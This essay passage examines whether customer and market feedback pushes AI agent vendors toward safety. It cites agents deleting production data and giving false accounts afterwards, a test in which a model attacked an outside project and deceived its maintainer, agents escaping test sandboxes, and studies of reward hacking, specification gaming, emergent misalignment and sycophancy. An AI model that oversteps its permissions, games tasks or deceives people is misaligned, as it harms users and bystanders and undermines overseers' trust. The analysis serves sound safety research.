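Both agents wrote apologetic explanations when asked what had happened. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and Cursor's listed the rules it had broken. These explanations made headlines, but they are weak evidence about causes because a language model can write a plausible account of its reasons whether or not it is true. Replit's agent had also just given Lemkin false information about his backups.

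In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the customers recovered data from a copy that the agent hadn't destroyed. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports a similar case from November 2026. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history. Customers who get everything back have less reason to leave, even though a surviving copy doesn't make the agent's mistake any less serious.

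### A television season that no agent deleted

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, weeks before its premiere. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Articles abroad repeated the story, including *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026).

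*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated the loss of the season and found that a person had made the mistake and no AI was involved. Mastiff's backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut the whole series again, which pushed the premiere from 22 November into 2027. Since no AI was involved, no agent held any permission in this case and no AI vendor had anything to change.

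TV4 investigated its own programme and has an interest in how the story looks, so its finding is not conclusive. Still, there is no good evidence against it, and the original claim came from unnamed sources. The case matters here because false blame weakens market discipline. If customers blame agents for deletions that people made, a vendor gains less by making its agent safer, since it will share the blame anyway. Someone responsible for a failed backup may also find it convenient to blame an agent.

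### Amazon blames the user

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, makes Kiro, a coding agent that its own engineers use. In December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending stopped working in one of its two regions in mainland China. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh (Reuters, February 2026) summarise a *Financial Times* report that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to that report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

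Amazon attributed the outage to "user error". It said that somebody had set the wrong permissions for a role, which determines what a person or program may do, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* also reports that, according to Amazon, its AI coding tool Kiro asks for authorisation by default and users decide what it may do. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

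The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, and the newspaper's describes what Kiro did. Neither explains why deletion seemed a sensible way to make the changes. *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error'* reports that employees told the *Financial Times* the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them. Under that rule, an agent's mistakes are the operator's. The rule is a reasonable way to make engineers careful, but it also shifts blame away from a product the company sells.

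There are no reports of lost data, and Amazon says the interruption was very limited and that it received no customer inquiries about it. If so, buyer feedback played no part. Amazon found the problem and tightened its rules itself, and people outside the company learned of it only because employees talked to a reporter. Companies that rely on a system have their own reasons to keep it running, whether or not customers notice a failure.

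A second dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes press reports about an internal document that first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Somebody removed that reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal page.

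In these cases, people disagree about whether to blame the agent, the person who gave it access or the system that obeyed. Outsiders can't settle it, because the logs can show which program sent a command but not which of the three was at fault. Amazon's customers have even less evidence, since they don't see the logs.

### What a clean record is worth

SaaStr recommends that companies start an agent with few permissions and give it more as it proves reliable. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but companies can learn very little about rare disasters from an agent's record of success.

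Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster on each task, and that the tasks are independent. Its chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a disaster is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 per cent. For a rival vendor's agent, the chance of a disaster on each task is 1 in 100,000.

| Tasks run | Chance of no disaster with the riskier agent | Chance of no disaster with the safer agent |
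|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 74.1% |

Suppose a buyer doesn't know which of the two agents they have and thinks either equally likely. After 1,000 tasks without a disaster, the probability that they have the safer one rises only from 50 to 52 per cent. After 30,000 such tasks, it would be 94 per cent. But a buyer who runs 20 tasks a day would need more than four years to complete that many, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then.

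Buyers who compare success rates can even choose the wrong product. Suppose the riskier agent completes 97 per cent of its tasks and the safer one 95 per cent. An ordinary failure costs the buyer 20 dollars, and a disaster costs 1 million. Over 1,000 tasks, ordinary failures cost about 600 dollars with the riskier agent and 1,000 dollars with the safer one. Disasters add an expected 100,000 dollars for the riskier agent and 10,000 for the safer one. The riskier agent is about nine times as expensive on average, but nine out of ten of its buyers will see only the lower bill for ordinary failures and think they chose well.

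A long run of successes can also make the next disaster more damaging, even if the chance of one per task stays the same. A buyer who has approved 1,000 harmless commands may reasonably get tired of approving them and let the agent work alone on live data.

Optimists can answer that a vendor sees far more than any one buyer. If 10,000 customers each run 1,000 tasks, the riskier agent will cause about 1,000 disasters, and the vendor would be unlikely to miss them. Some victims will also warn others publicly, as Lemkin and Crane did. This reply is strong where customers report their losses and the agent clearly caused them. Vendors also have a reason to collect such reports before journalists do.

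To compare vendors, however, buyers need to know how many tasks each product has run. If newspapers report ten disasters for each of two agents, but one has run ten times as many tasks, its disaster rate is one-tenth of the other's. Vendors know these numbers but rarely have to publish them. Public tests help with more common faults, such as the cheating on ordinary tasks that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records. But a tester would need tens of thousands of runs to measure a 1 in 10,000 risk.

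### What CrowdStrike's customers did

A failure of ordinary software shows how customers behave when they can't miss the problem. CrowdStrike sells security software that many large companies run on nearly all their computers. On 19 July 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

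Parametrix, which insures companies against computer outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, 5.4 billion dollars, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the loss. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its own loss at 500 million dollars. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta limited its liability to less than 10 million dollars. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence.

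Few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. The company reported that in the quarter ending in October 2024 it kept 97 per cent of its subscription revenue from existing customers, before counting additional sales to them. Its share price fell by about a third in the weeks after the outage but had passed its earlier level by late November.

The company added $153 million of annual subscription revenue that quarter, down from $223 million a year earlier, and it compensated customers with free products and flexible terms. It also began releasing updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. Market pressure probably contributed to these safer practices, even though almost no customers switched vendors.

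Staying with CrowdStrike was often sensible, because replacing security software across a large company is slow and risky, CrowdStrike had fixed the immediate fault, and a rival could make a similar mistake. But the vendor's losses were small compared with its customers'. Buyers also had nearly ideal information, since everyone knew within hours what had failed and who had made it. If buyers will stay even then, the threat of losing them may not give vendors enough reason to pay for expensive precautions against a rare disaster.

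AI agents could be easier to replace, particularly when they work on ordinary files, but they may become harder to replace as companies build their daily operations around them, as SaaStr has.

### Power, phones and factories

There is little public evidence about AI agents running power grids, telephone networks or industrial controls. None of the cases above involved such a system, and Amazon's Kiro outage affected only a tool for tracking costs. The lack of reports doesn't show that agents are safe there, because few operators may be using them or incidents may not become public.

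Failures in ordinary automation at this level can spread widely. An AWS outage in October 2025 lasted about 15 hours and took many companies' services offline, including ChatGPT. Amazon traced it to a fault in software that automatically manages internet addresses, and no AI agent was responsible. Customers who used several AWS services lost all of them at once and could do little but wait.

Trial and error is a poor way to learn in systems that control industrial equipment, because an error might leave a hospital without power. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries advised operators that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for such equipment. Operators who follow that advice will generate little market feedback about agents in these roles, but avoiding dangerous errors matters more than getting that feedback.

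| Condition | Ordinary failure, such as a broken web page | Rare disaster, such as a lost database |
|---|---|---|
| Fast verifiable feedback | Strong: the user sees the result and can check the logs | Partial: victims find out at once, but most buyers never see one |
| Attributability | Strong: the logs show which command failed | Partial: the agent's vendor, the host and the user can blame each other |
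| Repeat use | Strong: people use agents daily and can often switch | Partial: switching is harder once a business depends on the agent |
| Bounded damage | Strong, if the user can undo the action | Weak: the loss can ruin a business or harm outsiders |
| Competent evaluators | Partial: engineers can judge the work, but many users can't program | Weak: nobody can judge a 1 in 10,000 risk from their own records |

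### People who never chose the agent

Crane chose Cursor, but the car rental firms didn't, and the travellers waiting at their counters had probably never heard of PocketOS. They could complain to the rental firm, which could complain to PocketOS, which could complain to Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. Each company has some reason to pass the complaint on, but the pressure will weaken at every step if customers stay.

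An agent can also harm someone with no link to its user. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model tried to compromise a real software project outside the test and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, its October 2026 account. Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person didn't make an attack less likely, although when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A buyer who asked the model about its values would therefore have got a reassuring answer that didn't predict its behaviour. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

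Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work. The conditions were unusual, and customers normally have the safeguards switched on. But market feedback would not have discouraged the attacks. The maintainer wasn't a customer and had no subscription to cancel, and a customer whose agent succeeded this way might have been pleased.

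Regulators can act for people in the maintainer's position. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests. If they are right, neither the Act nor customers can discipline the companies for these escapes, because the agents weren't serving customers at the time.

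An investigation could also discourage disclosure. The public knows about these incidents because the companies and the institute reported them. If regulators fine companies that report incidents but not those that stay silent, companies will have a reason to disclose less, so regulators should punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

### Will insurers do the arithmetic?

A buyer with 1,000 tasks can't tell a risky agent from a safe one. An insurer could do so by covering 1,000 such buyers. Over their million tasks, the riskier agent in the example would cause about 100 disasters and the safer one about 10. An insurer that knew these figures could charge ten times as much to cover the riskier agent, and buyers would see the difference in risk reflected in the price.

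Many insurers have so far preferred to avoid the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company that has to bear its own losses may become more careful about what it lets an agent do, but a small firm may not discover the exclusion until it makes a claim.

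The insurers' caution is understandable, because they can cope with one client's large loss or with many small losses spread over time, but a bad update to a popular model could cause thousands of claims on the same day, much as CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of machines at once. Past claims wouldn't reveal that risk if no such failure had happened before.

In 2025, Armilla began offering insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI that performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure agents, combines insurance with a published standard and audits. The audits may prove more useful than the payouts, since an auditor can check permissions, backups and approval steps before anything goes wrong. The Replit and PocketOS failures both came from faults that a competent auditor could have found beforehand.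 These products are too new to show whether insured agents fail less often, and no policy is likely to be large enough to cover catastrophic losses that exceed a vendor's own assets.

### Counting incidents

Insurers and buyers need reliable records of AI failures. Several public databases collect reports of them, but these databases depend heavily on news stories and on what companies choose to reveal. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* handles the Kiro dispute well by recording both the newspaper's account and Amazon's denial. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data.

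A more detailed catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against what their users wanted. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and used some deception. No agent succeeded in disabling monitoring or erasing the evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught every case. This is encouraging for companies that monitor their agents, but many customers never read the logs, and the catalogue can't include cases that nobody caught.

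A simple count of incidents is also misleading. Of the 24 incidents the catalogue took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. A buyer who ranked vendors by the number of incidents would put Anthropic last, largely because it had published the most. Companies that sell protection against agents, in contrast, gain from a high count. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The cases are worth following up one by one, but the total is a poor estimate of how common such damage is.

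For better records, vendors would have to report serious incidents, near misses and the number of tasks their agents carried out. Airlines and their regulators can calculate accidents per million flights because they also count the flights that land safely. A rule for AI agents could start with deletions, payments and shutdowns that the user didn't authorise, which are fairly easy to define. It should cover cases like Lemkin's and Crane's even when the customer recovers everything.

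## Does pressure from one market improve a model everywhere it is used?

Programmers catch many of the faults in AI products, while patients and people with legal problems catch few. Programmers' complaints might partly make up for this by improving medical and legal advice too, because vendors often build many products on one model. The same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers, can power a coding agent, an airline's support bot and a health chatbot. If a vendor trains a fault out of the model because programmers complained, the fault may disappear for patients too. Vendors also sell different products under one name, so a scandal over one could reduce sales of the others.

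### One name on many products

Economists call the use of one name for several products umbrella branding. Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, modelled a firm that puts an established product's name on a new product whose quality buyers can judge only by using it. The name works like a bond that the firm can forfeit, because buyers disappointed by the new product may conclude that the old one is bad too. If the firm has enough to lose, it would do better to give a product it knows is poor a different name, so buyers have some reason to trust the familiar one.

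The risk of losing income from coding could give an AI vendor a reason to be careful with its health advice. The hypothetical vendor described earlier, whose product has hidden faults, saves 2 dollars per customer by being careless and can expect to lose only about 30 cents. If customers also bought a second product worth as much and dropped both together, the expected loss would double to about 60 cents, still less than the vendor saves. For care to be profitable, the vendor's other products would have to be worth about six times as much as this one.

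A vendor that uses the same name across markets loses more when a customer discovers a fault, but the shared name doesn't make customers more likely to discover one. It therefore does little for patients who never find out that their advice was bad.

Buyers sometimes punish a whole brand for one product's failure. Rasmusen (2016) describes research on a company that put a popular product's name on a new product, which failed. People who had been buying the parent brand then bought less of it. But *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* (Hakenes and Peitz) found that a firm may still choose to sell low-quality products under a shared name.

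A programmer who reads that ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of an asthma attack may reasonably keep using Codex, because the error is weak evidence about whether Codex writes sound code. Leaving Codex would make sense only if whatever caused that error also made Codex's code worse.

### Fixing the product without fixing the model

A vendor can often correct one product without changing the model that other products use. It can add instructions that users don't see, filter the model's output, or fine-tune a separate copy (train it further on a small set of examples). The three faults behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 all came from the product's settings and software. Fixing them helped programmers, but it would not have helped someone who asked the same model about a rash through a different product.

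A fix that works in one domain can do much less in another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. In one task, a model could meet a sales quota by recording an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. Models almost stopped doing this when the instructions ruled it out. Similar instructions made much less difference in programming tasks where one of the tests was wrong and a model could pass only by writing code to fit that test.

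A company with a cheating sales agent could therefore satisfy its customers by adding one sentence, and the model would behave as before everywhere else. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also point out that developers don't know every trick in advance. Developers will often add the sentence after somebody complains, so products whose users don't notice the trick won't get that sentence.

### How bad conduct spreads

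Some faults do spread from one domain to another. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment that Betley and others published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

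Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that further training on quietly sabotaged code makes it more likely to imitate a malicious one, whatever the topic.

The size of the effect varies widely. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and tested them on about 3,200 questions, leaving out any too close to the training topic. They scored the change in behavior from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible).

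| Model | Average change in conduct |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 |

The two newest models changed least, perhaps because developers have learned to make models more stable. But the training method reached only part of Qwen3.8, which has an unusual design, and this could explain its score. Ministral also lost some general ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence. Training on insecure code, the original cause, produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the 2025 experiment, although it made the models somewhat more discriminatory. Each result comes from a single training run and was scored by AI judges.

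Reward hacking can arise in ordinary training, so it is more relevant to markets than training a product to write insecure code, which no vendor would do deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with hints about how to cheat and incorrect tests that honest solutions would fail. By the end of training, it cheated almost every time. They then tested it in unrelated situations, including one where it worked as a trading assistant and could win a larger role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Five separately trained models that learned to cheat had average misalignment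 scores between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale that runs to 1. Models trained on a version with no way to cheat scored clearly lower.

If a vendor stops its model from cheating because programmers would otherwise leave, it may also prevent misconduct that no customer would have noticed.

But developers can also keep cheating from leading to other misconduct. Anthropic found that when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but didn't become broadly misaligned. This method, called inoculation prompting, seems to work because a model that has permission to cheat doesn't learn the role of a rule-breaker. Jose and Stastny replicated this benefit, but they cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found none. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly every time with a similar instruction and almost never after the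 researchers removed it.

Inoculation is a useful safety measure, but it makes programmers' complaints less informative about how the model behaves in other uses. A vendor that uses it could have a model that cheats at code but behaves well elsewhere. Fixing the cheating would then please programmers without making the model safer for anyone else.

Models can also keep misbehaving in situations nobody has tested. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen by accident in real training. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. But when asked for answers in a code-like format, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the effect persisted after further training on 10,000 good conversations.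 After inoculation, instructions worded like the one used in training could also bring the misconduct back.

A vendor that responds to complaints from one group of customers may fix a fault only in conversations like theirs. If the vendor's own tests also resemble those conversations, they will miss the fault where it remains.

### Does good conduct spread as well?

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested this directly. They trained two models in the same way except for the last 5 per cent of the training data. For one model, this was conversations about health, and the training rewarded conduct such as admitting uncertainty and avoiding unnecessary risk. The other model received more of the standard training.

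The model with the health training did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were statistically significant. On coding tasks that nobody could solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent. A third model, whose extra training covered many subjects but not health or science, improved on health tests.

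Good conduct can evidently spread between subjects, as bad conduct does, and this is important support for the commercial argument. OpenAI was testing its own models, often with its own tests, but the improvement also appeared on questions taken from real use. On those questions, a model trained on all the subjects beat the standard model on 14 of 16 tests, though the average margin was smaller, at 3.6 points.

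The result depended on what the training rewarded. In another comparison, the researchers kept the conversations on all the subjects but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of good conduct. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten tests, while rewarding good conduct had significantly improved results on seven. Customers' ratings are probably closer to the helpfulness reward than to the good-conduct one. If so, a vendor that trains on those ratings can't expect honesty to spread as a by-product. It would need people or models that can recognise and score good conduct.

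Some customers might also resist the model trained on all the subjects because they find its refusals annoying. It refused 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 per cent. But it scored 30.5 per cent on a test of real software engineering, up from 23.4 per cent. A vendor might therefore adopt this kind of training to please programmers and, as a side effect, make its health advice safer.

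Smaller experiments give reasons for both more and less optimism. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model with no prior safety training on good responses to requests about a single topic, either harassment or illegal acts. The model became safer across a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds that the researchers had removed from the training examples. But they used one small model from 2023, and almost any safety training would probably improve a model that had none.

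*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that raised 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured the effect on the other 23. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the intended one, and not always for the better. Fine-tuning a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests and more inclined to punish people. Given a description of the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of a side effect only 64 per cent of the time. Running the same training on a different model gave a much better forecast.

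A change that improves a model's coding is a reason to hope that its medical advice will improve too, but the vendor has to test the advice to know how the change affected it.

### When one market's gain is another's loss

Meeting the demands of one group of customers can also harm another. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for instance, reached people who asked ChatGPT about their symptoms as well as those who wanted company.

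In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote answers from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, then asked the models questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average.

| Type of question | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
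|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, and to 12 when they also expressed emotion. One warm model apologised to a sad user and agreed that the Earth was flat. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

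Fine-tuning alone didn't explain the errors, because three of the models stayed about as accurate or improved when the researchers trained them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a vendor that relied on those tests could have missed the loss of accuracy. The models are now old, and a developer could probably avoid much of the trade-off by rewarding warmth and accuracy together. But a vendor has a commercial reason to do so only if some of its customers can tell when a warm answer is wrong.

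Programmers' demands may have had a similar effect. Reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems step by step, has made models much better at programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after such training. Specification gaming became 32 to 170 per cent more common. On average, it rose by 301 per cent in coding tasks and 43 per cent in the others.

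The other tasks included ordinary office work. In one, a customer-service agent had to give every customer a link to rate its performance, and could game the task by withholding the link from angry customers. In another, an email assistant could hide a message that recommended replacing the assistant with a better product. A business would struggle to notice either trick, because the ratings would look excellent and the message would never arrive.

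Some of the increase may come from the newer models' greater ability, since the weaker models couldn't always get far enough in a task to cheat. Developers can also train reasoning models to cheat less, as the low rates for some newer models in Gray Swan's tracker suggest. But programmers would reward developers mainly for reducing the kinds of cheating that programmers catch.

Coding may also get improvements that other fields can't benefit from. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

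METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continue to improve exponentially on some tasks but are weaker on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

These results concern ability, but the explanation also applies to honesty. A developer can reward correct code millions of times because a computer checks each attempt in seconds, but it can't do the same for advice whose effects take years to appear. Medicine has some tasks with known answers, such as diagnostic puzzles, but nobody can quickly check whether a patient should have been reassured. Quick checks help customers punish bad work and help developers train models to do good work. Where such checks are missing,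 patients most need improvements driven by the coding market to carry over to medicine, but developers are least able to confirm that this has happened.

### From coding to medicine and infrastructure

Strong feedback in coding would justify optimism about medical advice if all of the following were true:

- Programmers punish a fault that has the same cause as the dangerous one in medicine. False reports that the tests passed might share a cause with false reassurance about symptoms, but a crashing program probably doesn't.
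- The vendor corrects the fault in training, not just in the coding product's instructions.
- The health product runs on the corrected model. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health ran on a small version of GPT-5, while programmers often pay for the most capable model.
- The correction still works in conversations that look nothing like coding, including those with frightened or mistaken users.
- Later training to please other customers, such as people who want a warmer chatbot, doesn't undo it.

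The evidence makes each of these plausible, but none is safe to assume. OpenAI's experiment tested transfer from health to coding, while the optimistic view depends on transfer from coding to health. To test that, a vendor could reward honest reporting in coding sessions alone, and an independent tester should then measure how often the version that patients use gives false reassurance about symptoms. The training would cost little more than OpenAI's experiment did.

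The case that market pressure carries over is stronger for infrastructure in one respect, because agents that manage servers do much the same work as coding agents and are sometimes the same product. For example, a coding assistant deleted PocketOS's database. If programmers push vendors to make agents ask before deleting anything, that behavior should carry over to many live systems.

However, programmers' feedback comes mainly from frequent mistakes that they can undo, so it may also teach agents to act without checking first. In a software project with a full version history, an agent can often delete a file and restore it later if someone objects, and programmers may prefer an agent that doesn't keep asking for permission. The same habit would be dangerous on a power grid, where the operator can't undo a blackout. Before connecting an agent to such a system, the operator would need tests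 of how it behaves when its actions are irreversible, even if programmers are satisfied with it.
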